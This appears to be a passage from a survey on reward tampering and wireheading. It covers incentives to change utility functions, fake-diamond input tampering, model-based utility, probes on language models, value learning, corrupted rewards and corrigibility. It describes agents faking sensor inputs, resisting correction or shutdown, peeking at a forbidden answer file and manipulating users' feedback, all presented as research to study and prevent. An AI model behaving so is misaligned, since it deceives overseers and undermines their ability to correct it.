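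Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found that whether an algorithm is classed as "off-policy" or "on-policy" doesn't predict how it responds to interference. Researchers usually class Q-learning as off-policy, because it learns about a policy other than the one it is following, and Sarsa as on-policy, but one extension of Sarsa eventually behaves like Q-learning. Developers therefore need to check the particular algorithm they use. These results concern interference with an agent's actions, so they are only suggestive about changes to its reward function.

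### Three assumptions and how they fail

Everitt and colleagues' results depend on arrows that are missing from their diagrams. Each missing arrow is an assumption about the world.

The reward function must be *private*, which means that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. It is not private if others can read it. An agent might then change its reward function to convince them that it will cooperate. Omohundro, crediting Carl Shulman, describes a more threatening case in which an agent adds a desire for revenge to its utility function and shows the function to a rival. The rival then leaves the agent alone because it believes the agent would retaliate even if doing so caused the agent great harm. The agent is better off after the change, as judged by its original utility function.

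An agent short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it doesn't expect to use, though Omohundro thinks this is unlikely to matter much. Rivals look like a more serious problem. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) argues that many kinds of advanced AI might change their utility functions for strategic reasons, and that the changes would probably depend on how intelligent the AI was. If so, the assumption that an agent will leave its utility function alone is weakest for highly capable agents that deal with one another, which are also the agents for which a guarantee would be most useful.

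The reward function must also be *uninformative* about how the world will change. If a user reacts whenever the agent's reward function changes, and the reaction reveals something useful, a TI-considering agent might alter the function just to see the reaction. A TI-ignoring agent doesn't need this assumption if it plans as though it will never observe its later reward functions.

Finally, the reward function must be *state-based*, so that it scores the state of the world and not the reward function itself. Omohundro gives the failing example of a utility function that counts how long the stored utility function has the value zero. The best way to maximise it is to overwrite the stored function with zero. Designers are unlikely to build that, but they might break the same assumption by penalising every change to the reward function. The penalty would discourage tampering, but it would also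 give the agent a reason to resist the user's corrections. Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out that a realistic agent doesn't need the penalty, which could also block useful changes, such as a rewrite that makes the program run faster.

### A practical test

This work was purely theoretical for years, until *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turned it into a training method. The agent can't inspect an explicit reward function, so it learns a model of its reward from experience. A new experience could therefore teach it to value something the designers didn't intend.

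The method therefore treats each surprising experience as a proposed change to the agent. It makes two copies of the agent and trains one with the new experience and one without it. It then predicts how each copy would behave and scores both using the original agent's current estimate of reward. The agent learns from the experience only if the copy trained on it scores at least as well as the other.

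One test used a version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid with a switch that raises the observed reward for a rock to +10, while the intended reward stays at −1. The agent first trained in the same grid without the switch. When it later found the switch, a copy of the agent that learned from the experience pushed more rocks. This behavior got a low score under the agent's original reward estimate, so the agent discarded the experience.

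Across four grid tasks and three simulated robots, the method did about as well as an agent trained on the intended reward, while ordinary learners exploited the flaws. On the robot tasks, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

If the agent's estimate of a policy's performance is never off by more than ε, the estimated difference between two policies is off by at most 2ε. An agent using the method will therefore reject any experience that would lower its true performance by more than 2ε. But nothing ensures that ε is small, and the limit applies to one experience at a time, so small losses could add up.

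The results also depended heavily on the agent's starting point. In one grid task, an agent with no training on clean data exploited the flaw just as an ordinary learner did, while 300 steps of such training prevented this in every run. Opryshko and colleagues also tried dropping the comparison between copies and freezing the reward model after the clean training. This worked as well as training on the intended reward in five of the seven tasks. Much of the protection in these tasks thus seems to come from learning a good estimate of reward before meeting the flaw. The comparison was worth adding where that estimate contained mistakes.

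### Is the present reward function any good?

An agent that applies its present reward function will still behave badly if that function is flawed. Opryshko and colleagues say that their method would not have stopped the boat that circled for points, because the agent would already have learned to value the points. The 2016 theorem has the same limit, because Everitt, Filan and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its original utility function. They concede that this makes the realistic agent's success "nearly tautological".

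The realistic agent can make its initial flaws permanent. If its designers intended its utility function to improve as it learned more, it would have a reason to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. It might also stop exploring, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers utility in the short term. A TI-ignoring agent would let someone fix these problems, but that person has to notice the flaw and know what to replace it with. Another approach is to have the agent learn the intended reward function from people, which gives it a reason to care about the evidence they provide.

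All these designs also assume an agent that consults a reward function as it plans. A language model trained with rewards usually has no reward function to consult when it acts, so developers can't simply tell it to use the current one. If training has made the model want to please graders, the theory suggests that it may try to protect that desire, but doesn't provide a way to remove it.

An incentive to leave the reward function alone also does not stop an agent from falsifying the function's inputs. The realistic chess player would not replace its utility function, but it might reprogram the chessboard to report a win. In one of Opryshko and colleagues' grids, the agent's task is to water tomatoes, but a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato. Agents trained with their method avoided the bucket only when the researchers supplied a model of the world that the bucket could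 not distort. Everitt and colleagues' main remedy for such cases is to base reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations.

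## Can a goal refer to the world instead of the agent's observations?

An agent that leaves its reward function alone can still feed it false information. Everitt and colleagues show this in another version of their rocks-and-diamonds grid. The agent sees only four nearby squares, and the reward function counts the diamonds that appear in the goal area. Each time the agent steps on a certain tile, a fake diamond covers one of the four squares and stays in view wherever the agent goes, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. The agent earns the most reward by covering all four squares with fakes and then walking to the goal area, where the unaltered reward function counts them as diamonds.

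In this grid the agent and the reward function share a camera, so covering the lens also blocks the agent's own view, which it may need for planning. If they had separate cameras, the agent could tamper with the reward function's camera and still see where it was going.

The obvious remedy is to reward real diamonds instead of visible ones. To do this, designers have to decide what to compute from observations, because the agent and the reward function have no other access to the world.

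### Rewarding the whole record

A *history-based* reward function receives every action and observation so far, not just the latest observation, so the reward can depend on exactly how the agent has behaved. Everitt and colleagues point out that if some fixed policy reliably does the task, there is a history-based function that prevents input tampering by rewarding the agent only for as long as its history matches that policy. In the grid, this function would reward an agent that took one step up and one step right and then stopped, but not one that went off to collect fake diamonds.

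This is true but of little practical use, because a designer who already knew the right actions could program the agent to take them. Reinforcement learning is useful when people can recognise success but don't know the best way to achieve it. They would need a history-based function that identifies success however it is achieved, which is hard to write when the agent can change how its observations relate to the facts. Such a function also can't prevent the agent from replacing it, because once replaced it no longer determines the reward.

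### Computing utility from a model

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard proposes that the agent first infer a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then compute utility from the states of that model.

Hibbard gives an everyday example. While writing, Hibbard could not see the family dogs but believed they were in the kitchen and, since they made no noise, resting. Hibbard cared about their happiness and judged them reasonably happy using a mental model, without currently observing them. A film on television would show things that weren't happening, but it would change only Hibbard's beliefs about a make-believe world.

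The formula is

*u*(*h*) = Σ *P*(*z* | *h*, *q*) × *u*<sub>*q*</sub>(*h*, *z*), summed over every *z*.

Here *h* is the record of actions and observations, and *q* is the model that best explains it, with a preference for simple models. Each *z* is one way the hidden parts of the model might have developed. The agent scores each possibility, multiplies each score by the probability of that possibility given the record, and adds up the results. If the dogs have a 90 per cent chance of being happy according to the model, and the agent scores happy dogs 1 and unhappy dogs 0, the utility is 0.9.

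The record has to include the agent's actions as well as its observations. An agent that has just taped a picture of a diamond to its lens sees a diamond, and it can know that the diamond is fake only by remembering that it taped the picture there. Ring and Orseau's agents chose the delusion box because their utility depended on observations alone, so this result doesn't contradict Hibbard's argument.

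### Why the agent avoids the delusion box

In one of Hibbard's two formal examples, the agent can directly observe a variable with two values, like a light that is on or off. The light takes a random value every fourth step, with equal odds of on and off, and stays the same in between. The agent also has a simple delusion box that lets it replace what it sees with either value.

1. During a training period, the agent learns how the light behaves. If it turns the box on for a step or two and then off again, the value it saw before comes back. Something other than its own view must have stored that value, so the agent's model comes to include a light that is separate from what the agent sees.
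2. The designers wrote the goal before the agent had a model. The agent scores 1 whenever its previous action matches "the environment variable that is observed", and 0 otherwise. In the finished model this phrase picks out the light, so the agent has to predict whether the light will be on or off.
3. With the box off, the agent is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the other. Its average score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875.
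4. With the box always on, the agent can't see the light and has to guess every time, so its average score is 0.5.

An agent scored on whether its prediction matched what it *saw* would instead set the box to display its own prediction, because it could then score 1 at every step.

Hibbard's agent avoids the box because it needs information about the light, not because a rule forbids using it. It could use the box without loss on steps when it already knew what the light would do. In the other example, the goal concerns a variable that the agent never observes and has to infer from two others. One of these has a 1 per cent chance of changing unexpectedly at each step, so even one step with the box on slightly reduces accuracy. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) puts the agent's accuracy in that example at 99 per cent with the box off and 50 per cent with it on.

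In a fully predictable world, an agent with a perfect model would have no reason to keep observing. Hibbard replies that our universe is not fully predictable. Even then, ceasing to observe seems fairly harmless, because a false picture of the world still wouldn't raise the agent's score.

A more serious limit, which Hibbard concedes, is that two examples don't prove that agents of this kind avoid self-delusion in general. In both examples, the agent's actions don't affect the variable in its goal, so it can only observe and predict that variable. Real agents change the things their goals refer to, and might damage their own models in doing so.

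The agent's model also has to be accurate. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, argues that agents with bad models have simpler and more serious problems than wireheading, like someone who tries to dry their hair with a pistol. This is a fair reply to the charge that model errors are a special weakness of this design, but Hibbard raises another difficulty in the later book. Any learned model is approximate, and so is the utility function computed from it, so the agent should revise both as it learns. An agent that maximises its present, approximate utility might try to prevent those revisions, just as the realistic agent tries to avoid correction.

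### When the encoding changes

Everitt and colleagues analyse Hibbard's idea as *belief-based* reward. An agent that plans ahead usually keeps a *belief state*, a summary of the parts of its history that help it predict what it will observe next. The reward function takes this summary as its input instead of the observations, which the agent uses only to keep its beliefs accurate.

A belief state is a list of numbers, and different models can encode the same belief differently. Suppose the world is in state 1 or state 2, and the agent is 90 per cent sure of state 1. One model might encode this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the designers want state 1 and the agent uses the first encoding, they can set the reward equal to the first number. If the agent later switches to the other encoding, the first number becomes its confidence in state 2. The agent will then work to bring about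 state 2, although neither the world nor the reward function has changed.

The switch might come from tampering or from further training. A TI-considering agent, which takes such changes into account when it plans, may have reason to keep its old model even if a new one would predict better. It could also accept the new model and rewrite the reward function to match. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its model will never change, so it has no reason to influence the model. This result assumes the reward function stays fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

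Even then, belief-based reward prevents input tampering only if the reward function interprets the beliefs correctly. Otherwise the agent may find beliefs that the function wrongly rewards as success. Everitt and colleagues find it reassuring that if an agent doesn't tamper with its model, its beliefs keep a stable relation to the world, so people could in principle learn to interpret them. But ordinary training can change this relation, and the designers would then have to update the reward function to match.

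The beliefs must also contain the relevant facts. In the grid with the fake diamonds, trying to add a fifth fake clears the lens. The real diamonds may then come back into view, so a model trained to predict observations has to keep track of them. If nothing could ever clear the lens, predicting observations would not require the model to keep track of where the real diamonds were.

### Finding "human" or "happy" in the model

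Basing utility on a model makes it harder for the agent to fool itself, but it also makes the goal more difficult for designers to specify. In chess, the designers know the environment completely and can define the goal in terms of the board. For an agent that learns about the physical world, they have to write a description and hope that it matches something in a model the agent hasn't built yet. Hibbard's example is a utility function that equals 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent must find what represents John Smith in its model, and then what represents his health. The description may match nothing, or several things. *Model-based Utility Functions* suggests using text, images or sounds as descriptions, but assumes that algorithms exist to do the matching.

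Even a simple goal can be hard to define in terms of the world. The online article *ontology identification* considers an agent that should make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms that are each bonded to four others. AIXI can't have this goal, because its hypotheses are arbitrary computer programs. Designers know that a program's output predicts the data from AIXI's camera, but there is no general rule for finding diamonds inside the program. They could restrict the agent to causal models, as Hibbard does, and define diamonds as whatever causes pictures of diamonds. This might still fail if the best causal model worked by simulating some other program.

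The agent's understanding of physics may also change. Suppose designers who know nothing of atomic nuclei build an agent that can only consider universes made of indivisible atoms. When it sees evidence of nuclear physics, its simplest explanation will be that a giant computer made of ordinary atoms is simulating nuclear physics and controlling its camera. The agent will then care only about diamonds in the universe that contains the computer. A sensible agent would instead conclude that carbon atoms had always consisted of a nucleus with six protons and the surrounding electrons.

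*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) offers a partial method for translating an agent's goal when its model of the world changes. In the paper's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end, then learns that there are five. The method looks for a mapping between the two models that lets each one predict the other's results as well as possible. In the best mapping de Blanc's program found, each end of the new corridor matched the same end of the old one, and the new middle position corresponded about equally to the two old middle ones. Scoring each new position by the old ones it maps to gives 1 for the right-hand end and 0 everywhere else, as most people would expect. But de Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models.

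A translation may also involve a moral choice. An agent that learns about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more than ordinary carbon, counts as carbon. *Ontology identification* compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Someone who defines "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities has in effect decided how much chimpanzees matter.

AIXI avoids all this because its goal refers to its own inputs, which mean the same thing whatever it learns about physics. But an agent with such a goal can fake those inputs. Designers can make this harder by defining the goal in terms of the world, at the risk that the goal may stop making sense when the agent's model improves.

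Human goals have the same difficulty. People want others, including people they will never meet, to be happy and not just look happy. *The Pointers Problem* notes that someone might also want ghosts to be happy. An AI that used this person's model of the world would inherit the mistaken belief in ghosts, while an AI that used a better model would find nothing in it that the wish could refer to.

### Do people already work this way?

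Hibbard thinks people already have model-based goals, and uses addiction as evidence. He avoids methamphetamine because it would end his concern for his health and family, which matter to him now. But this reasoning depends on judging the future by one's present motives. An agent could do that whether its goals referred to the world or to its observations, so the example supports keeping the present utility function more than it supports basing utility on a model.

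Tomasik (2014), a writer on ethics and AI, describes a continuum from simple rewards, such as the taste of sugar, to goals that depend on richer models of the world. Even the taste of sugar involves a crude model, since the brain treats a certain signal as a sign of sugar, but that model doesn't distinguish sugar from a convincing sweetener. A richer model includes the fact that sweeteners exist, what is printed on the packet, and how far to trust labels. Parents' concern for their children lies further along, because it depends on beliefs about how the children are doing.

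If this is right, an agent whose reward is based on its beliefs can still be deceived, though a better model makes this harder. The agent won't be fooled by a picture it knows it has put in front of its own camera, but it might be fooled by a picture someone else put there, or by an effect of its own actions that it didn't foresee.

Tomasik argues that people rarely fake their own beliefs because they can't do so at will. An animal running from a predator can't decide to believe it is relaxing on a beach, since its brain can't directly rewrite its beliefs. People sometimes drift into comforting beliefs through wishful thinking. They can also manipulate their beliefs indirectly, for example by joining a cult because they expect it to persuade them.

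This is mixed evidence for Hibbard's proposal. It shows that a mind can have goals about things it can't currently observe. But people's inability to edit their own beliefs partly protects them, and a program that can rewrite its own memory lacks this protection.

For AI, Tomasik therefore relies on the agent judging each action by the beliefs and goals it has beforehand, much as the realistic chess player judges changes to its utility function. An AI that learns has to change its beliefs, so it would need to check each proposed change in this way. Opryshko and colleagues' training method applies a similar check to new experiences. Tomasik calls the argument speculative, mentions having heard of AIs that wireheaded themselves, and agrees that specifying goals that resemble human values would still be hard.

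### Locating concepts in learned models

Hibbard assumed in 2012 that designers could find their concepts in a model the agent had learned for itself. Researchers have since made progress on finding them, both in theory and with language models.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent's concept must also be present, in some form, in another agent's model. They consider two agents that make the same predictions but may use different hidden variables to do so. A concept is certain to carry over if it meets two conditions:

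- *Mediation*: given the value of the concept, each part of the world provides no further information about the others.
- *Redundancy*: each part on its own is enough to work out the concept's value.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions. Anyone can determine it from any large enough portion of the gas, and once they know it, the details of one portion don't help predict the details of another. The other agent's variables must account for everything the portions have in common, including their temperature, so those variables must determine it. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that no other kind of concept has this guarantee, and show that the results hold approximately when the conditions do.

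Concepts that meet these conditions don't always exist. Happiness looks like a difficult case because a single piece of evidence is often not enough to determine how someone feels. What looks like a smile, for example, may be a grimace. The theorem also doesn't show how to find a concept inside a particular network.

The usual tool for that is a *probe*, a simple function trained to predict some property from a network's internal activity. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to supply the reward for training a language model, Gemma-3-12B-IT, to correct its own false statements. This is closely related to belief-based reward. The probes read the internal activity of a frozen copy of the original model, not of the model in training. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which uses probes to reward a model for writing good training problems, also uses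 a frozen copy. In both cases, freezing the copy prevents the reward from shifting as the trained model's internal states change. Keeping the encoding fixed deals with the problem of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), but the copy never learns anything new.

The complete system produced 58 per cent fewer false statements than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of this reduction came from the trained model making fewer false statements in the first place. Another 13 came from corrections that fixed an error, and 35 from inserting corrections into the text while the model was still writing, which made later errors less likely.

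Probes can also discourage cheating. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), a model had to write sums that reached a target number. It could learn the pattern behind the targets or read the answer from a file that it was told not to open. The researchers used a probe to find a direction in the model's internal activity and reduced the reward for attempts that expressed it. The rate of peeking fell to 0.4 per cent or less. The model solved 71 per cent of problems honestly when the direction came from a frozen copy of the model, and 48 to 60 per cent when it came from the model in training. Discarding the attempts in which the model peeked did not reliably stop the cheating.

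These results show that designers can sometimes use a concept in a learned model as part of a goal, which Hibbard could only assume. But someone still has to define the concept. Prasad and colleagues trained their probes on labels from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web. A probe may therefore learn to imitate its labels instead of finding a concept that the network already had, a concern that *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) traces to work from 2019. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that research on probes doesn't always distinguish the world from the data. For example, a probe may detect pictures of diamonds without detecting whether real diamonds are present.

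So probes are easiest to trust when someone can check the labels. A grader can look up whether a date in an essay is correct. But it would have to judge whether people are happy largely from what they say and do, and a capable agent could influence both.

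## Can an agent learn what people value without corrupting the evidence?

If nobody can write down what people value, an agent has to learn it from evidence such as people's ratings, instructions and behaviour. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) proposed such agents and called them *value learners*. A value learner starts with many possible utility functions and a rule for what counts as evidence about them. It updates the probability it assigns to each function as evidence comes in.

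The agent scores each possible future by the utility functions it would believe in if that future came about. The online article *value learners and wireheading* explains why with a drone that has to bring someone a sandwich, either at home or at work. Suppose the right delivery is worth 1, the drone thinks both places equally likely, and finding out takes 0.1 off the score. If the drone judges by its present beliefs, delivering to either place is worth 0.5 whatever it finds out, so finding out lowers its score to 0.4. If it judges by the beliefs it will have afterwards, it expects to deliver to the right place and score 0.9, which is more than the 0.5 it expects from guessing, so it has a reason to find out.

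An agent that judges the future by its present reward function gains nothing by changing that function, but an agent that learns what people value might gain by seeking evidence that gives it an easy goal. According to the article, the agent can't deliberately make one utility function more likely if its beliefs follow the rules of probability. But if people supply the evidence, the agent may be able to influence those people. The article suggests asking whether the agent would benefit from pressing a magic button that rewrote people's brains.

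### Choosing which parent to ask

Learning values differs from learning facts because the agent already has some values while it learns others. Armstrong (2015) pointed out in *Motivated Value Selection* that the agent's existing values can give it a motive to manipulate what it learns.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. A banker's reward is 10 and a doctor's is 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing which parent to ask. Even if asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under either goal, the child will ask her, because 10 − 1 is more than 1. Yet a child who already had either goal would do better by asking the father and avoiding that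 reduction.

Armstrong and colleagues call this way of learning *riggable*. Learning is *unriggable* if nothing the agent does can change, on average, which goal it ends up with. They show that unriggable learning isn't always safe. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and its goal will be for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals, so that it will want its own side to lose. "White wins" and "black wins" each still have a 50 per cent chance of becoming its goal, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

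A stronger condition rules this out. Learning is *uninfluenceable* if the right goal depends only on facts the agent can't change, and evidence only reveals those facts. For example, if both parents are certain to agree, asking either one just tells the child what they think.

### Reward as evidence

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) applies value learning to an agent that receives ordinary rewards. In its chess example, a judge looks at the board and gives a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. The reward reaches the agent through a sensor that the agent could alter. The agent tries to maximise the utility function that the judge's rewards are based on, and treats each reward as evidence about that function.

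This change alone makes no difference. When the agent receives a reward *r* in some position, it rules out every utility function that gives that position a different value. The expected utility is then exactly *r*, so the agent ranks its options as a reward maximiser would.

For example, suppose the agent thinks there is a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1, the correct value, and a one-third chance that it is worth 1. If the agent loses without tampering with the sensor, its expected utility is −2/3 + 1/3 = −1/3. If it loses with the sensor fixed at 1, there seems to be proof that losing is good, and its expected utility is 1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way, so the agent prefers to lose and fake the evidence.

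Everitt and Hutter therefore let the agent take an action only if two probabilities are equal for every reward *r* and every state *s* the action could lead to. The first, *B*(*r* | *s*), is the probability the agent assigns to observing reward *r* in state *s*, given everything it knows, including the condition of its sensor. The second, *C*(*r* | *s*), is the probability it assigns to *r* being the true value of *s*, given its beliefs about the utility function.

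Based on its beliefs about utility, a chess agent that has no idea which positions are wins would give each of the three rewards a probability of 1/3. If it clamps the sensor at 1, it can predict with certainty that it will observe a reward of 1. The rule bars the action because the two probabilities for that reward, 1/3 and 1, differ. The designers don't have to list the ways of tampering or work out from the agent's internal state whether the sensor still works.

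The main theorem is that this agent gains nothing from changing its reward. The value of an action *a* is

*V*(*a*) = Σ *B*(*s* | *a*) × *B*(*r* | *s*) × *C*(*u* | *s*, *r*) × *u*(*s*),

summed over every state *s*, reward *r* and utility function *u*. The proof takes three steps:

1. By Bayes' theorem, *C*(*u* | *s*, *r*) = *C*(*u*) × *C*(*r* | *s*, *u*) / *C*(*r* | *s*).
2. For any permitted action, *B*(*r* | *s*) equals *C*(*r* | *s*), so the two cancel. This leaves *C*(*u*) × *C*(*r* | *s*, *u*).
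3. For each utility function, the probabilities *C*(*r* | *s*, *u*) add up to 1 over all rewards, which leaves only *C*(*u*).

The value of action *a* is therefore Σ *B*(*s* | *a*) × *C*(*u*) × *u*(*s*). This formula no longer includes the observed reward, so the agent compares actions by the states they lead to, like Hibbard's agents with utility over world states.

The agent can still learn from the reward once it arrives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change anyone's belief about whether there is milk, but seeing milk should. Tampering with the reward is like deciding to look while holding up a picture of milk.

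They also tested the rule in a toy model with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor settings. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state in which the sensor was stuck at the maximum reward. Under most settings of the model, the rule allowed the new agent to choose only states in which the sensor reported the reward accurately.

The theorem covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. The coin-toss game suggests what might go wrong over a longer period. If the agent thought wins and losses were equally likely, a sensor that swapped the two would satisfy the rule, because each reward would be as likely as before. The agent could then learn from the swapped rewards that it should lose.

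### Where the starting beliefs come from

The largest open problem is choosing *C*(*u*), the agent's starting beliefs about the utility function. These beliefs must match the agent's reward predictions whenever the sensor is intact, or the rule will bar harmless actions.

Everitt and Hutter suggest finding a few states where the designers are sure the sensor works, such as states from supervised trials. The designers can then solve for starting beliefs that reproduce the agent's reward predictions in those states. In the toy model, two such states were enough to recover the probabilities of ten utility functions. A real agent would need a far longer list of functions, and the true one might not be on it. The predictions would probably match only approximately, and Everitt and Hutter don't know how much mismatch the theorem can tolerate.

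The list must also exclude, or give little weight to, any utility function that values the observed reward itself. Such a function fits whatever reward the agent receives, so no evidence could count against it, and an agent that came to believe it was correct would have a reason to tamper with the reward.

### When the evidence is already wrong

Everitt and Hutter assume that the sensor goes wrong only if the agent deliberately alters it, but sensors also fail by accident, and people make mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) models all these cases with a *corrupt reward decision process*. Every state has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1, and the two differ in corrupt states. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum observed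 reward.

If any pattern of errors in the observed reward is possible, no agent can reliably do well. Every world has a counterpart in which a true reward of 0.9 becomes 0.1, 0.8 becomes 0.2, and so on, but different errors make the observed rewards the same. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both, and if it averages a true reward of 0.9 in one, it averages 0.1 in the other.

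Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues formalize this as a "no free lunch" theorem about *regret*, the difference between the true reward an agent earns and what it could have earned if it had known the truth. Any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. In the shower example, the robot might suspect that the shower reward is false and bake cakes instead, but it can't tell whether the cake reward is the false one.

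The agent therefore needs some knowledge about the errors, but that may not be enough. Suppose it knows that only a few states are corrupt and that many have high rewards, and it can stay in any state. Even if it uses reward only as evidence, it can still do almost as badly as possible. After exploring, it settles in whichever state its evidence favours. If that state is corrupt, the agent never finds out, because it observes a state's reward only while it is there.

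Learning about a state from elsewhere solves this problem. Suppose there are two states and at most one is corrupt:

- An ordinary agent observes a reward of 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. Either observation could be false, so the true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1.
- Another agent can ask about both states from either one, and hears "0 and 1" each time. If this were wrong, both states would have to be corrupt, so the agent knows that it is right.

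An agent can generally learn a state's true reward if it can ask about it from a state known to be safe. It can also take a majority vote if it can ask from more than twice as many states as could be corrupt. The robot could therefore leave the shower and ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower was a good idea. A training method called decoupled approval also separates the action that people judge from the one the agent takes.

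Stories and careful laboratory evaluations can provide this kind of evidence because they can describe almost any situation. Watching people provides less of it. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, an agent infers what a person wants from their actions, which mostly reveal how they value the situations within their reach. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues construct a case in which the agent misreads the person's actions in one state as a wish to remain there. Because no other state provides evidence about that wish, the agent never leaves.

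Cross-checking works best for errors that depend on where the agent is, such as those caused by a faulty sensor. If people give the same mistaken answer wherever the agent asks, the majority answer will be wrong.

### Choosing at random among good options

An agent that can't cross-check its rewards can still avoid relying on the highest one through *quantilisation*, or choosing at random from the options that score above some threshold.

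Suppose there are 1,000 states, at most one is corrupt, and true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a threshold of about 0.968, the agent chooses at random from roughly 32 states. It has at most about a 1 in 32 chance of picking the corrupt one, so its expected true reward is at least 0.968 × 31/32, or about 0.94. A reward maximiser might always choose the corrupt state and get almost no true reward.

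Random choice helps because the corrupt states are often the ones that look best. It would not help if errors were scattered at random. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues tested the idea on a small grid with one corrupt tile, which displayed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. The goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. The table gives average rewards per step over 100 runs.

| Agent | Goal tiles | Observed reward | True reward |
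|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Quantiliser, threshold 0.2 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| Quantiliser, threshold 0.8 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Q-learning | 4 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Quantiliser, threshold 0.2 | 4 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Quantiliser, threshold 0.8 | 4 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

With four goals, the quantiliser usually found a good tile, though its results varied widely between runs. With one goal and a high threshold, it barely outperformed Q-learning. Quantilisation therefore depends on having many more good options than corrupt ones. In the boat race, circling scored only about 20 per cent more than winning, so a quantiliser would give up little reward by choosing among many ways to win.

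The guarantee is much weaker when the agent has to keep moving between rewarding states, as it usually does. Choosing at random among plans can also fail, because many of them may lead to the same corrupt state. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues define a version that chooses among separate sources of reward, but it needs too much data and computation to be practical.

A similar problem arises when a program generates several answers with a language model and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that this can lead to reward hacking if the scores are accurate only for typical answers. The paper proposes lowering the scores of unusual answers, so that the program is less likely to choose one whose high score is unreliable.

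### Learning the intended reward function directly

Everitt and colleagues describe another approach, *direct learning*, in which the agent tries to maximise the intended reward and uses whatever people tell it as evidence about that reward. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is an example.

In the causal diagram, what the user says can affect the intended reward only by changing the agent's later actions. The agent can therefore gain by influencing the user's feedback only if this makes the feedback more informative. This requires the feedback to meet the same kind of conditions as a private, uninformative and state-based reward function. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, unlike a TI-ignoring agent, a direct learner that trusts the user goes to them as soon as it can, then collects diamonds.

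The main weakness is that the agent needs a model of how people's feedback depends on what they want. The agent can't learn this model from experience because it never observes the intended reward, so the designers have to supply the model. They might assume that people usually choose actions that serve their goals. But feedback the agent has corrupted won't follow that pattern, so the agent may misinterpret it.

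A mistaken model can also lead the agent to ignore corrections. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) proves that a robot of this kind won't obey even a person's first order if the order makes no sense under any preferences the robot considers possible. For example, a robot that had never considered that people might want quiet could ignore an order to stop vacuuming. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) finds that an agent may ignore a shutdown command if a sign error in its model of the reward makes it mistake good outcomes for bad ones.

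A direct learner normally accepts shutdown because it takes the command as evidence that being off is better. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), it may disregard the command if it thinks the person is likely wrong. *Human Control* (2023) proves that the agent will shut down when asked if four conditions hold, including that the person never asks unnecessarily and that the agent knows everything the person has observed. These conditions are demanding, since people may want to switch off a machine because they have noticed something it hasn't.

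The agent might also change what people want. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies an assistant that learns a person's preferences while helping them. The preferences may change from round to round, but the whole sequence is fixed before the first round, so the assistant can't influence it. The paper proves that, without this restriction, what an assistant can learn is fundamentally limited. The paper's guarantees don't cover a social media feed that changes its users' tastes.

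An agent that wants information can be dangerous even when it interprets that information correctly. Everitt and colleagues warn that a direct learner might forcibly interrogate the user about their preferences.

### What the user would have said

Designers can also give an agent a goal that depends on what would have happened without its interference. Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions about a reward function in an envelope. If the agent must maximise the function that someone wrote an hour ago, it can't influence its goal. If it must maximise the function that will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write that function itself. But if it must maximise the function that would have been in the envelope if nobody had turned the agent on, writing its own function doesn't change its goal.

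*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives the example of a robot at a concert. The robot gives wristbands to people it judges old enough to drink, and later serves drinks. It gets a reward of 1 for serving someone with a wristband and −1 for serving someone without one. It also gets −1 for asking to see identification, or if a random human check finds that it made a mistake. These checks cover only 1 per cent of visitors, so the robot gives everyone a wristband to serve more drinks.

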